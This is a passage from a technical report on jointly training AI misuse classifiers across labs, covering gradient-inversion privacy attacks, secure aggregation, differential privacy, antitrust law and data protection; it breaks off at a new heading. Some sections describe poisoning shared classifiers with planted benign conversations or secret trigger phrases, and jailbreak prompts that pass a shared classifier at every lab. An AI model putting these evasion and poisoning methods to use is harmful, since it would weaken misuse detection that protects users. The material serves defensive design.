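Training on many conversations at once mixes their embeddings, but a single conversation can still contribute a large share of the gradient. Suppose a batch contains 999 benign conversations that each score 0.001 and one new scam that scores 0.1. The gradient is the sum of the embeddings, each multiplied by *s* − *y*, its score minus its label. These factors total 0.999 for the benign conversations and −0.9 for the scam. The scam therefore counts almost as much as the 999 benign conversations combined, and it is probably the conversation the lab most wants to keep from its rivals.

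### Measured recovery rates

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to training a misuse classifier. The attack targeted EmbeddingGemma-300M, a Google model with 300 million parameters, while it was learning to sort texts into two classes. The attacker was a server that could see one participant's gradient. The table shows how much of the text the server recovered, measured by ROUGE-1, which compares the tokens in two texts regardless of order (100 is a perfect match). All texts were 16 tokens long.

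| Texts in the batch | No noise | Slight noise in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 | 48.1 |
| 4 | 80.9 | 20.4 |
| 16 | 60.3 | 22.3 |

Longer texts were harder to put in order. For a single text of 256 tokens, ROUGE-1 was 64.5, but a version that accounts for word order was 26.5. An attacker would then know many of the words but be unable to read the sentences. This can still be harmful if the words include a name and an illness.

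Taking many local steps before sending an update gives little protection. *DAGER* (2024) recovered text from GPT-2's update after the model had trained on 16 film-review sentences in batches of four. The recovered text's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the original, was 98.4 after two passes over the data and 96.0 after 20 passes (80 local steps). The attack failed when the total number of tokens approached the model's width, the length of its internal vectors, so larger models were more vulnerable. With 128 sentences in a batch, the attack mostly failed on GPT-2, but ROUGE-1 stayed above 98 on the wider Llama-2 7B.

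*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that the threat of gradient inversion has been underestimated because it was unclear whether these attacks work under practical conditions, such as when training uses dropout. This common technique randomly switches off parts of the network.

### What another lab can recover

The attacker need not be the server, since any lab can subtract its own contribution from the average update. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered text from what remains:

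1. The attacker finds out which tokens the other participants used. In many models, the gradient for a token's input vector is zero unless the token appeared in the text.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens.
3. It checks whether each candidate's gradient is present in the remainder.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches again, since the others are now easier to find.

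Four other participants each contributed 32 sentences of 16 tokens. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and produced no false ones. The first search found 51, and repeated subtraction found the other 49. In a test on emails from the energy company Enron, the recovered sentences included names, phone numbers and a home address.

Clipping the gradients did not help prevent recovery, and neither did 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. Adding random noise cut exact recovery to zero at every level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. Recovery also fell towards zero as the amount of text grew to 65,536 tokens, the most they tested. If five other labs each trained on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens, the remainder would contain 25 million tokens, almost 400 times as many.

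The attack also worked best on one type of network that was learning to predict the next word. That task produces an error signal at every word, whereas a misuse classifier gets only one or a few labels per conversation. A rival lab would therefore probably recover much less from a classifier trained on large batches. Labs that average after every step to avoid client drift should compute each step on many thousands of conversations, although the example of the new scam shows that large batches alone don't guarantee privacy.

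### Categories and incidents

An update can reveal information about a lab's training data even if nobody recovers a sentence of it. *Advances in Robust Federated Learning*, a survey by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), lists two such attacks. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. Property inference recovers general facts about the data, such as how common each label is.

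Some of what an update reveals can be read without a sophisticated attack. If the classifier has a separate output for each misuse category and a lab masks the loss for categories it doesn't label, its update leaves the weights for those outputs unchanged. Anyone who sees the update can therefore list the categories the lab labels.

The update can also reveal an incident. The gradient of an output's bias equals the average score minus the share of conversations labelled "yes". If a lab normally labels 1% of its conversations as fraud and the average fraud score is also 1%, this gradient is zero. If a new kind of fraud that the classifier misses raises the share to 5%, the gradient becomes −0.04. A rival could conclude that the lab has a fraud problem before the lab has told anyone.

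The timing of updates also reveals information. If labs hold extra rounds when a new attack appears, the other labs can infer from a request for an extra round that someone has found an attack. This may be acceptable, since the round is meant to warn them, but the requesting lab should know that it is disclosing the incident.

### Secure aggregation step by step

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The basic version works as follows:

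1. Each pair of labs agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every parameter. They do this by a key exchange that the server cannot read.
2. One lab in the pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.
3. Every lab sends its masked update to the server.
4. The server adds them up. Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all the masks cancel.

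In an example with three labs and one parameter, labs A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 66.

| Lab | Real update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40, +17 | 60 |
| B | 5 | −40, +66 | 31 |
| C | −2 | −17, −66 | −85 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server can divide 6 by 3 to get the average but cannot recover any lab's unmasked update. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that a masked update looks completely random. If the labs have agreed on unequal weights, each multiplies its update by its weight before adding the masks.

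If a lab drops out halfway through a round, some masks do not cancel. Protocols for phones solve this by giving the other participants pieces of each phone's secret, so that they can reconstruct the missing masks. In a group of six labs, the other five could instead repeat the round without the absent lab, but they must not release two sums computed from the same updates. If the server received the sum for all six labs and then the sum for five of them, the difference would be the sixth lab's update.

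Secure aggregation also fails to hide a lab's update for a category that no other lab labels. If only one of six labs labels romance scams, the other five send zeros for that output, so the sum for that output is exactly the one lab's update. The labs could keep the output out of the shared model until more of them label the category, but they would then lose one of the main benefits of training together.

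### How many labs must attend

If only two labs take part in a round, each can still calculate the other's update by subtracting its own from the total. With three labs, one acting alone can calculate only the sum of the other two updates, but two could work together to calculate the third's.

In general, if *m* labs attend and up to *t* of them collude, the colluding labs can remove their own *t* updates. What remains is the sum of *m* − *t* updates from honest labs. For this to contain at least two updates, the federation needs

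*m* ≥ *t* + 2

A round needs at least three labs if none collude, because with only two, each could subtract its own update from the average and recover the other's. It needs at least four if two might collude. A server that follows the protocol does not raise these minimums, because every lab already learns the average from the new model. A dishonest server could invent participants, so the labs should verify one another's identities directly.

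This is the minimum for hiding which lab sent what, but the text may still be recoverable. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered sentences from the combined updates of four participants. A stricter rule would require at least three honest updates in the sum, so at least five labs would have to take part if two might collude. If each of six labs attends 95% of rounds independently, a five-lab minimum cancels about 3% of rounds and a four-lab minimum about 0.2%. At 80% attendance, these figures rise to 34% and 10%.

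The labs would need to apply the rule to each category as well as to the whole model, and to count only labs that have trained that category's output. They should also limit each lab's weight, because if one lab has 90% of the weight, the sum is mostly its own update, no matter which other labs take part. They should be careful when the set of participating labs changes between two rounds. If a lab drops out when the model has nearly settled and the labs' updates change little, the difference between the two rounds' sums is roughly what that lab usually sends.

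### Privacy for a conversation, a user or a lab

Secure aggregation hides who sent an update but adds no uncertainty to the result. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much the trained model can depend on any one part of the data. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one unit, and let *M* be the training procedure, including its random noise. Training is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

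*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> × *P*(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

With *ε* = 1, a result that has a 1% chance without the unit has at most about a 2.7% chance with it, plus the tiny allowance *δ*. An observer therefore learns little about whether the unit was in the data. What the guarantee is worth depends on the unit:

- **Conversation.** The model would be nearly the same without any one conversation. This protects someone who mentioned a secret once. But the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of conversations, so *ε* = 0.1 for one conversation becomes about 10 for a user with 100 of them. Since e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000, that user has practically no guarantee.
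- **User.** The model would be nearly the same without everything that one user wrote.
- **Lab.** The model would be nearly the same if one lab had never taken part. This would also hide the lab's categories and incidents.

The training procedure first clips each unit's contribution, shrinking it if its norm (overall length) exceeds a limit *C*. It then adds random noise to the sum of the contributions. The standard deviation of the noise for each parameter is *C* times a number called the noise multiplier.

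For privacy at the level of a whole lab, the noise overwhelms the updates. Take a classifier with 500,000 trainable parameters and a noise multiplier of 1. The noise in the sum has a norm of about *C* × √500,000, or 707*C*. The server then divides by the number of participants:

| Participants | Norm of the noise in the average | Largest possible norm of the average update |
|---|---|---|
| 6 labs | 118*C* | *C* |
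| 10,000 phones | 0.07*C* | *C* |

With six labs, the noise is at least 118 times as large as the update. Most of the noise points in directions unrelated to misuse, but the server has no way to identify those directions, so the noise moves the whole model at random.

Even this much noise would give little privacy. One round with a noise multiplier of 1 gives *ε* of about 4.4 for *δ* = 0.00001, and 100 rounds give about 92. A federation of phones gets a much better guarantee from the same noise because each phone joins only a few randomly chosen rounds, and an observer does not know which. Labs get little of this benefit because they join nearly every round and their rivals know that they do.

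Lab-level privacy also conflicts with the purpose of the federation. It requires the model to be nearly the same whether or not any one lab takes part, so the model could not learn much about a scam that only one lab has seen.

### Adding noise inside each lab

A better arrangement is for each lab to protect its own users before it sends an update. The lab groups its conversations by user, clips each user's contribution to *C*, sums the clipped contributions, adds noise, and divides by the number of users. With 100,000 users in a round, the norm of the noise falls from 118*C* to about 0.007*C*. Averaging six such updates reduces it to about 0.003*C*.

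The classifier can still learn a pattern that several users share. If 50 of the 100,000 users encounter the same scam and their contributions agree, together they move the average by up to 0.0005*C*. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.00001*C*, so the signal is up to 50 times as strong. A single user's contribution is no stronger than the noise. User-level privacy therefore hides an attack that only one account has tried, and labs would have to share it as a written example.

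*Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (Behnia, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) shows that when participants add noise before sending their updates, the privacy guarantee holds whatever the server does. The method tracks each participant's privacy loss separately. This suits labs that miss rounds, because a lab that trains more often reveals more and reaches its privacy limit sooner. The method reduced accuracy by about 1% compared with standard ways of calculating the noise. It protects individual records, so a lab would have to treat all of a user's conversations as one record to protect that user.

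Labs would also have to decide who counts as a user. A business account may carry messages from thousands of people, and one person may have several accounts. People who use several labs' models have less protection. If three labs each guarantee *ε* = 1 for the same person, the combined guarantee is about *ε* = 3.

The amount of noise should be based on a proper privacy calculation, because noise that defeats today's attack may not defeat the next one. In tests by Kalikman and colleagues on a model that predicts the next word, slight noise reduced DAGER's recovery to zero, but their own attack still had a ROUGE-1 of 71.1 for a single text with 100 times as much noise. Differential privacy limits what any attack can reveal, including attacks not yet invented.

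Hiding each individual user does not hide a lab's business secrets. A sudden rise in fraud, for example, affects many users, so it remains visible in the lab's update. Labs need secure aggregation to hide such patterns, in addition to the protection for individual users.

### What privacy costs in grooming detection

*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant measurement of how this noise affects a classifier's performance. Its classifier was trained to detect adults trying to lure children into sexual exploitation online, using logistic regression on 768-number embeddings from the language model BERT. Most of the federated versions had 10,000 simulated participants, each representing a user, and a random 10% took part in each of 100 rounds.

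Few users meet a predator, so most participants had only harmless conversations of their own. The researchers therefore gave each participant 20 extra conversation segments, half of them examples of grooming, from a common set they treated as public.

One study compared three ways of adding noise. The first adds it to the embeddings. The second adds it during local training, which protects individual pieces of a conversation. The third clips each user's update and adds noise to the sum, which protects everything a user wrote. F-latency is the F1 score multiplied by a measure of how early in a conversation the warning comes.

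| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | F-latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, no noise | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Noise in the embeddings | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Noise in local training | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Noise in the sum (user level) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

User-level privacy with *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.00001 lowered F1 by only 0.01. It did better than adding noise during local training, even though it protects more, because the noise is added once, to the sum of many users' updates. The *ε* of 1 reported for noise in local training understates the total privacy loss because it does not account for users taking part in several rounds.

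Chehbouni and colleagues point out two drawbacks of user-level noise. Users have to trust the server, because it receives each user's update before adding the noise, and the method needs many participants. Neither is a serious problem inside a lab, which already holds its users' conversations and has far more than 10,000 users.

The noise could still reduce performance more in a misuse classifier than in the grooming classifier, which had only 769 parameters. For a classifier with 500,000 parameters, the norm of the noise would be about 25 times as large with the same number of users. The grooming classifier's training set also contained only 86 predatory conversations, in which the "children" were adults posing as children to catch offenders.

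Without noise, federated training reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers set both classifiers' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the federated classifier's F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for one trained on pooled data. Before that adjustment, the federated classifier had scored higher, at 0.82 against 0.75, but the pooled one was flagging more harmless conversations.

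### Faulty and hostile updates

A bad update can come from an honest mistake, such as a lab reversing its labels or using a learning rate 100 times too high. Clipping limits the damage from an oversized update. If five labs send 1 for some parameter and the sixth sends 100, the average is 17.5. If clipping caps each value at 2, the average is about 1.2. But clipping doesn't correct an update of normal size that points in the wrong direction.

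A hostile update could come from an employee or an intruder who wants the classifier to miss a certain kind of misuse. Users could also cause one without breaking into the lab, because they write the training data. A fraud ring could hold thousands of harmless conversations containing the phrases it uses to open its scams. Reviewers would correctly label them "benign", and the classifier could learn to treat those phrases as a sign of innocence. Someone could also put the vocabulary of a group they dislike into obvious misuse so that the classifier flags innocent members of that group.

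Lab-specific classifiers have this weakness too, but in a federation, text planted at one lab can affect all six. The clipping that protects users' privacy also limits the effect of planted text. If no user can contribute more than *C* and a round includes 100,000 users, one account can move the lab's average by at most *C*/100,000. A thousand fake accounts could still move it by *C*/100, so labs also need to detect fake accounts and review samples of the conversations they train on.

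A minority of hostile participants can make a jointly trained chat model much less safe. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1-8B across participants, some of whom used harmful examples. The model scored 90.8 out of 100 on a rule-based safety measure when every participant was honest, 60.8 when 20% were hostile and 51.7 when 30% were. One hostile lab among six would be 17% of participants. Plain averaging offered little protection in this experiment, though a misuse classifier may respond differently.

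### Why outlier filters can remove the best evidence

A common defence is to replace the average with a statistic that ignores extreme values. The median takes the middle value for each parameter. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both work well when honest participants send similar updates, because a hostile update then stands out.

Labs' updates are not similar. Suppose only one of six labs has seen a new attack, and the classifier must raise a certain parameter to detect it. That lab sends an update of 12 for the parameter, and the other five send 0.

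| Labs that have seen the attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When only one lab has seen an attack, the median and the trimmed mean discard its update, even though the federation exists to share that information. This happens in every round until a second or third lab has seen the attack. The server cannot fix this by examining the numbers more closely, because a hostile lab could also send 12.

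Such filters can also fail to stop an attack. With 30% hostile participants, Tao and colleagues measured a safety score of 51.5 for the trimmed mean, slightly worse than plain averaging. The best of the seven existing filters they tested scored 61.7. Before the federation starts, their own method trains a small classifier on labelled examples of normal and malicious updates. During training, the method uses this classifier to check each participant's update and give suspicious ones less weight. Three versions scored between 84.4 and 91.9. However, the method needs examples of malicious updates in advance, and an update from a lab that has seen a real but unfamiliar attack might also look suspicious.

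All these checks require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Labs that want both privacy and protection against bad updates therefore have to test the shared model after each round. Each lab could run the new model on a private set of labelled conversations and reject it if detection has become noticeably worse in any category. This would catch many mistakes, such as reversed labels, but not a model that misses misuse only when a secret phrase is present, because no lab would have that phrase in its tests.

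A failed test also doesn't identify the lab responsible. Repeating the round with a different lab left out each time would identify it, but comparing the sums would reveal every lab's update. As a compromise, each lab can send a digital fingerprint of its update before the round. If a test fails, an independent auditor can ask to see the labs' updates and check them against the fingerprints. The updates stay hidden from rival labs, and the auditor sees them only if a test fails.

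The server can also be at fault, for example by leaving out an update or adding one of its own. Behnia and colleagues include a check in which participants exchange encrypted copies of their updates and verify that the server combined the right ones. This proves that the sum is correct, but not that the participants produced their updates honestly.

### Shared blind spots

Even if every lab submits honest updates, labs that rely on the same classifier will miss the same misuse. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past it at one lab can use that prompt at all the others, even if the first lab bans their account. The classifier's parameters would also be stored on six companies' systems, and a leak from any one of them would let attackers test prompts in private until they find one that works at every lab.

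Whether a shared classifier is safer than separate ones depends on the attacker. Suppose each of six labs has its own classifier, and each independently misses 5% of attacks. An attacker who tries the same prompt at every lab has a 26% chance of getting past at least one of them (1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>). With a shared classifier that also misses 5%, the chance falls to 5%, but a prompt that works at one lab works at all six. Sharing is therefore better against someone who needs only one success with a fixed prompt, but worse against someone who can keep searching for a weakness and then exploit it on a large scale.

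Labs can reduce this risk by keeping their own classifiers and acting when either their own or the shared one flags a conversation. If the shared classifier misses 5% of attacks, a lab's own misses 10%, and their errors are independent, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. False positives also add up, so to keep the combined rate within 0.1%, the lab could limit each classifier to 0.05%, and both would then miss somewhat more attacks.

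The shared classifier and a lab's own probe will make some of the same errors, because both can misclassify the same unusual wording. Their errors will overlap most if the lab trained its probe on the shared classifier's scores, because the probe also learns the shared classifier's mistakes. To get a check that avoids learning those mistakes, a lab needs at least one classifier trained only on labels from its own reviewers.

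## Law, incentives and the right to leave

A lab that keeps its own classifier and sets its own thresholds also faces less legal risk, because competition law targets agreements that replace rivals' separate decisions. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

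### Sharing warnings and agreeing on limits

Labs can tell each other about new jailbreaks and still decide separately what their models will answer, but not if they agree to refuse every request the classifier scores above 0.8. Customers could then no longer turn to a more permissive lab, so a court might see the threshold as an agreement on what each company will sell. Just Security raises this problem for labs that jointly delay new models. Courts could see such a delay as a limit on output, which they may condemn automatically, and public safety arguments do poorly even under the rule of reason.

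A common list of categories carries less risk, because it determines what reviewers label, not what a lab blocks. A lab can help train the classifier to detect sexual role-play and never act on the result. But if the labs average conflicting labels and all use a threshold of 0.5, they will all apply the majority's rule without having explicitly agreed to it. Letting each lab set its own threshold therefore has a legal purpose as well as a technical one.

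Training can also reveal commercial information. If each lab's updates are weighted by the size of its dataset, the weights show how many conversations it has labelled, and an update can reveal a rise in fraud. Fixed weights and secure aggregation hide much of this. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a joint government and industry centre for AI threat information, and argues that mixing anonymised data there, rather than among the companies, lowers the antitrust risk. The same reasoning favours having an independent organisation run the federation's server.

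### Missing guidance

In late 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the general guidelines on working with competitors that had been in place since 2000. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they gave company lawyers some idea of how enforcers would view a collaboration. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the two agencies were working on an update.

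Six large developers exchange threat information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress on 4 June 2026, and his written statement asks for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Just Security quotes him as saying that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. If lawyers are this cautious about discussing a shared threat, they will probably be more cautious about training a model jointly.

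Some existing antitrust procedures would suit a shared classifier better than urgent security work. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion on a planned collaboration. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, and that registering a joint research venture generally requires a formal contract. Labs that train together would need a contract anyway, and could wait months for an answer before the first training round. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

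### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 two senators, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, and two representatives, Bob Latta and George Whitesides, introduced a bill that would exempt some of this work from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
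- AI substantially helping someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
- People substantially losing the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system.
- AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Unauthorised access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

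Companies could exchange "information or assistance" about these risks. Assistance includes software and data, so model updates would probably qualify. But the listed risks do not include ordinary fraud, harassment or sexual role-play. The exchange must also serve a listed security purpose exclusively, with no more than an "insubstantial part" serving any other. A single classifier that covers both biological weapons and romance scams might therefore lose the exemption. Labs could train a separate classifier for the listed risks, but the exemption would not cover the rest of their shared work.

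A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. Recipients of information would need internal controls on other uses of it. The bill's information-sharing provisions do not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. The attorney general could seek an injunction if a company failed to prove its case, or if the collaboration was likely to increase the listed risks overall. A shared classifier with a serious blind spot might raise the question of whether it increased those risks.

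The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the release or use of AI, but only if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing. A common blocking threshold might require this notice, but exchanging updates would not. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), describes the notice requirement more broadly, as covering any coordinated action.

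In August 2026, FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no House action since the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. A second route is the annual defence bill, in which senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No exemption is known to have become law by early December.

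### For and against an exemption

Supporters point to cybersecurity, where the two agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about threats. According to an article in Just Security, that statement did not bind private plaintiffs or settle claims under state law, which left enough doubt for Congress to pass an explicit exemption the next year. The article comes from supporters of the bill who developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors' offices.

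Private lawsuits are a real possibility. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) describes a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. Even a legal exemption may not last. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps the 2015 law's liability protections in force only until 11 December 2026.

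Opponents distrust the companies' motives. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for permission to coordinate slower development, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

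The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a law.

Most of this dispute is about slowing AI development, which joint training does not require. If each lab still decides what to block, a shared classifier restricts competition much less than a joint delay would. A business review letter might be enough for a first trial, though it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

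### Data protection

An antitrust exemption would not change privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including information that someone could extract from a model. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

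Updates could fail that test more easily than the finished model, since attackers have reconstructed whole sentences from updates. The UK Information Commissioner's Office warns in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies that the information participants share in federated learning can indirectly expose their training data. If a rival could realistically recover a user's words from an update, sending that update may count as disclosing personal data. Secure aggregation and user-level noise therefore matter legally, although neither guarantees that an update is anonymous.

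Training on old conversations raises a separate problem, even if they never leave the lab. Under the GDPR, a new use of personal data must normally be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected it, unless the person consents. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards apply. Detecting misuse of a lab's own service is close to the original purpose, while improving five competitors' classifiers is further from it.

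The Board cites fraud detection and improved threat detection as examples of interests that could justify training without consent. But a company must also show that the processing is necessary and that users' rights do not outweigh its interest. If synthetic examples would work as well as joint training, a regulator could ask why the labs needed real conversations.

One lab's mistake could also affect the others. Under the Board's opinion, regulators can order the deletion of unlawfully used data or, in some cases, of the model trained on it. The Board also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully. Each member of a federation would therefore need some assurance that the others had used their data lawfully.

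In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) describes the Act's exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, and protecting the provider's rights and property. Companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, though critics often question whether that is enough. The FTC warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly and retroactively changes its terms to allow AI training or data sharing with third parties. Labs should therefore tell users about joint training before it starts.

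### Who gains and who gives

Even where the law allows joint training, the largest lab may see little reason to join. Suppose one lab has 900,000 labelled conversations and five others have 20,000 each, all drawn from similar traffic. As a rough model, suppose a classifier's avoidable error is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples.

| Lab | Examples alone | Examples together | Reduction in avoidable error |
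|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Each small lab | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 86% |

The large lab supplies 90% of the data and gains least. A small lab also has little reason to do its share of the work. If it took the model but contributed nothing, the other labs would still have 980,000 examples, and the model's error would be only 1% higher.

Differences in the labs' traffic reduce this imbalance. If only a small lab has seen a certain scam, the large lab gains a category it could not have learned alone. The large lab may also value a better classifier at its rivals, because users it bans can move to them. But it pays for the labelling while its rivals get much of the benefit, so it might ask them to pay a fee or fund reviewers.

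### What contribution rules can check

A lab that wants the model without doing the work can take part in every round and send an update of zero. If the server checks for zeros, the lab can return the previous round's average with a little noise added. Secure aggregation makes both tricks harder to detect.

Some duties are easy to verify. The server can record attendance, and the labs can require each member to label an agreed set of public prompts. An auditor can inspect a sample of the records a lab says it trained on. If 5% of those records have false labels that the auditor can recognise, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one.

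Such a sample doesn't show what a lab left out. To find unreported misuse, the auditor would have to search the lab's ordinary logs. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, that means searching about 10,000 conversations for each case, which would be expensive and would expose many innocent users' conversations to an outsider. An auditor also can't easily tell whether a lab held back the newest attack it had seen to protect an investigation or to gain an advantage.

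Rewarding labs for measured improvement has a similar weakness. The federation could compare the model's performance with and without each lab's update, but a lab with unique examples of a romance scam would get no credit if the common test contained no such scams. The comparison would also expose individual labs' updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. Requiring attendance and a minimum amount of audited labelling is more practical. Even then, denying the model to a small competitor could lead to a claim that the other labs were boycotting it.

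### When labs exclude one another

A lab may want to join a federation without using a particular rival's updates, because of a legal order, a commercial dispute or doubts about the rival's data. Rosendal and Oprescu (2026), in *A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning*, distinguish several forms of exclusion. A participant can reject another's updates, keep its own updates out of another's model, or both. It can also withhold part of its data or withdraw completely, and any of these can be temporary.

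Leaving the rejected lab out of one average, the simplest solution, keeps out its influence only in the first round. Suppose labs A, B and C return whole models, which the server averages, and lab A rejects lab C. A parameter starts at 0 in all three models. Lab C's training moves it to 30, while the other two labs leave it at 0. The server gives lab A the average of A and B, which is 0, and gives labs B and C the average of all three, which is 10. In the next round, even if training changes nothing, lab B returns 10 and lab A's new average is 5. A sixth of lab C's change has reached lab A through lab B.

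Rosendal and Oprescu prevent this by training a separate version of the model, called a track, for each pattern of exclusions:

1. The server works out which labs may contribute to each lab's model.
2. It merges tracks that have the same members.
3. Each lab trains a separate copy for every track it belongs to.
4. The server averages each track separately, so lab B's work on one never enters another.

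In the example, one track contains labs A and B, and the other contains labs A, B and C. Lab A uses only the first track's model but must also train the second's, so that labs B and C receive a contribution computed from that track's model. Lab A gets no direct benefit from this extra work, so it has a reason to do it badly.

In simulations with up to 50 participants, training took most of the time, while the server worked out the tracks in less than a millisecond per round. If each of six labs rejects a different rival, there can be six tracks with five members each, so every lab trains five copies of the model instead of one. The experiments used handwritten digits and engine data on a single computer, so they do not show how well the scheme would work for a large text classifier.

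Tracks also weaken privacy. The track for labs A and B has only two members, too few to hide either lab's update. In the first round, subtracting one track's sum from the other's gives lab C's update. Rosendal and Oprescu themselves warn of attacks that compare models.

The isolation is also incomplete when labs A and C reject each other but lab B wants updates from both. Lab B's track then includes all three labs, and labs A and C must download its model to train it. Neither uses that model for its own users, but each receives a model the other helped train. If a court order or contract forbids that, lab B cannot have a joint track with both.

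### Removing a departed lab's contribution

A lab that leaves can stop sending updates immediately, but its past updates still influence the model. Rosendal and Oprescu call an exclusion "deep" if it also removes that influence. This requires either recalculating the model's history or using federated unlearning, which covers methods intended to undo a participant's effect on a trained model.

Recalculating the shared model after a lab leaves takes more than dropping that lab's old updates from the averages. Suppose lab A's optimum is 0 and lab B's is 100. In every round, each lab moves the model halfway to its own optimum, and the server averages the results. Starting from 0, the shared model moves to 25 and then to 37.5, at which point lab B leaves. Without lab B, the model would have stayed at 0. If the server replays only lab A's stored updates, it gets −12.5, because lab A's second update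 undid part of lab B's influence. If the server uses lab A's latest local model instead, it gets 12.5, which still contains some of that influence.

Rosendal and Oprescu tested a rewind that averages the stored models again without those of the excluded participant. This can leave traces of a departed lab if the remaining labs trained on models that lab had influenced. Secure aggregation rules out even this method because the server never stores individual updates.

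The reliable way to remove a departing lab's influence is to return to a version of the classifier from before that lab's first round and retrain without it. This requires the other labs to still have their old data, which they may have deleted for privacy reasons. If a founding member left, training would have to start from the beginning. Labs would also have to retrain any probes that learned from the shared classifier's scores, since those probes carry the departing lab's influence too.

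A contract could let the remaining labs keep using existing versions of the classifier that include a departed lab's contribution, and set a date for fully retraining it without that contribution. That would give each lab a workable right to leave, but the labs could not use the contract to waive their users' rights. If a regulator found that the departed lab had used conversations unlawfully, the others might have to stop using the classifier before its replacement was ready.

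## What experiments with federated harm detection have found

A lab weighing these obligations will want to know how much more accurate a federated classifier would be than one trained only on its own data. Comparing the federated classifier with one trained on pooled data also measures how much accuracy the labs lose by keeping conversations separate. Few studies of harmful text make both comparisons, and all the studies below simulate their participants.

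### Tweets divided among simulated users

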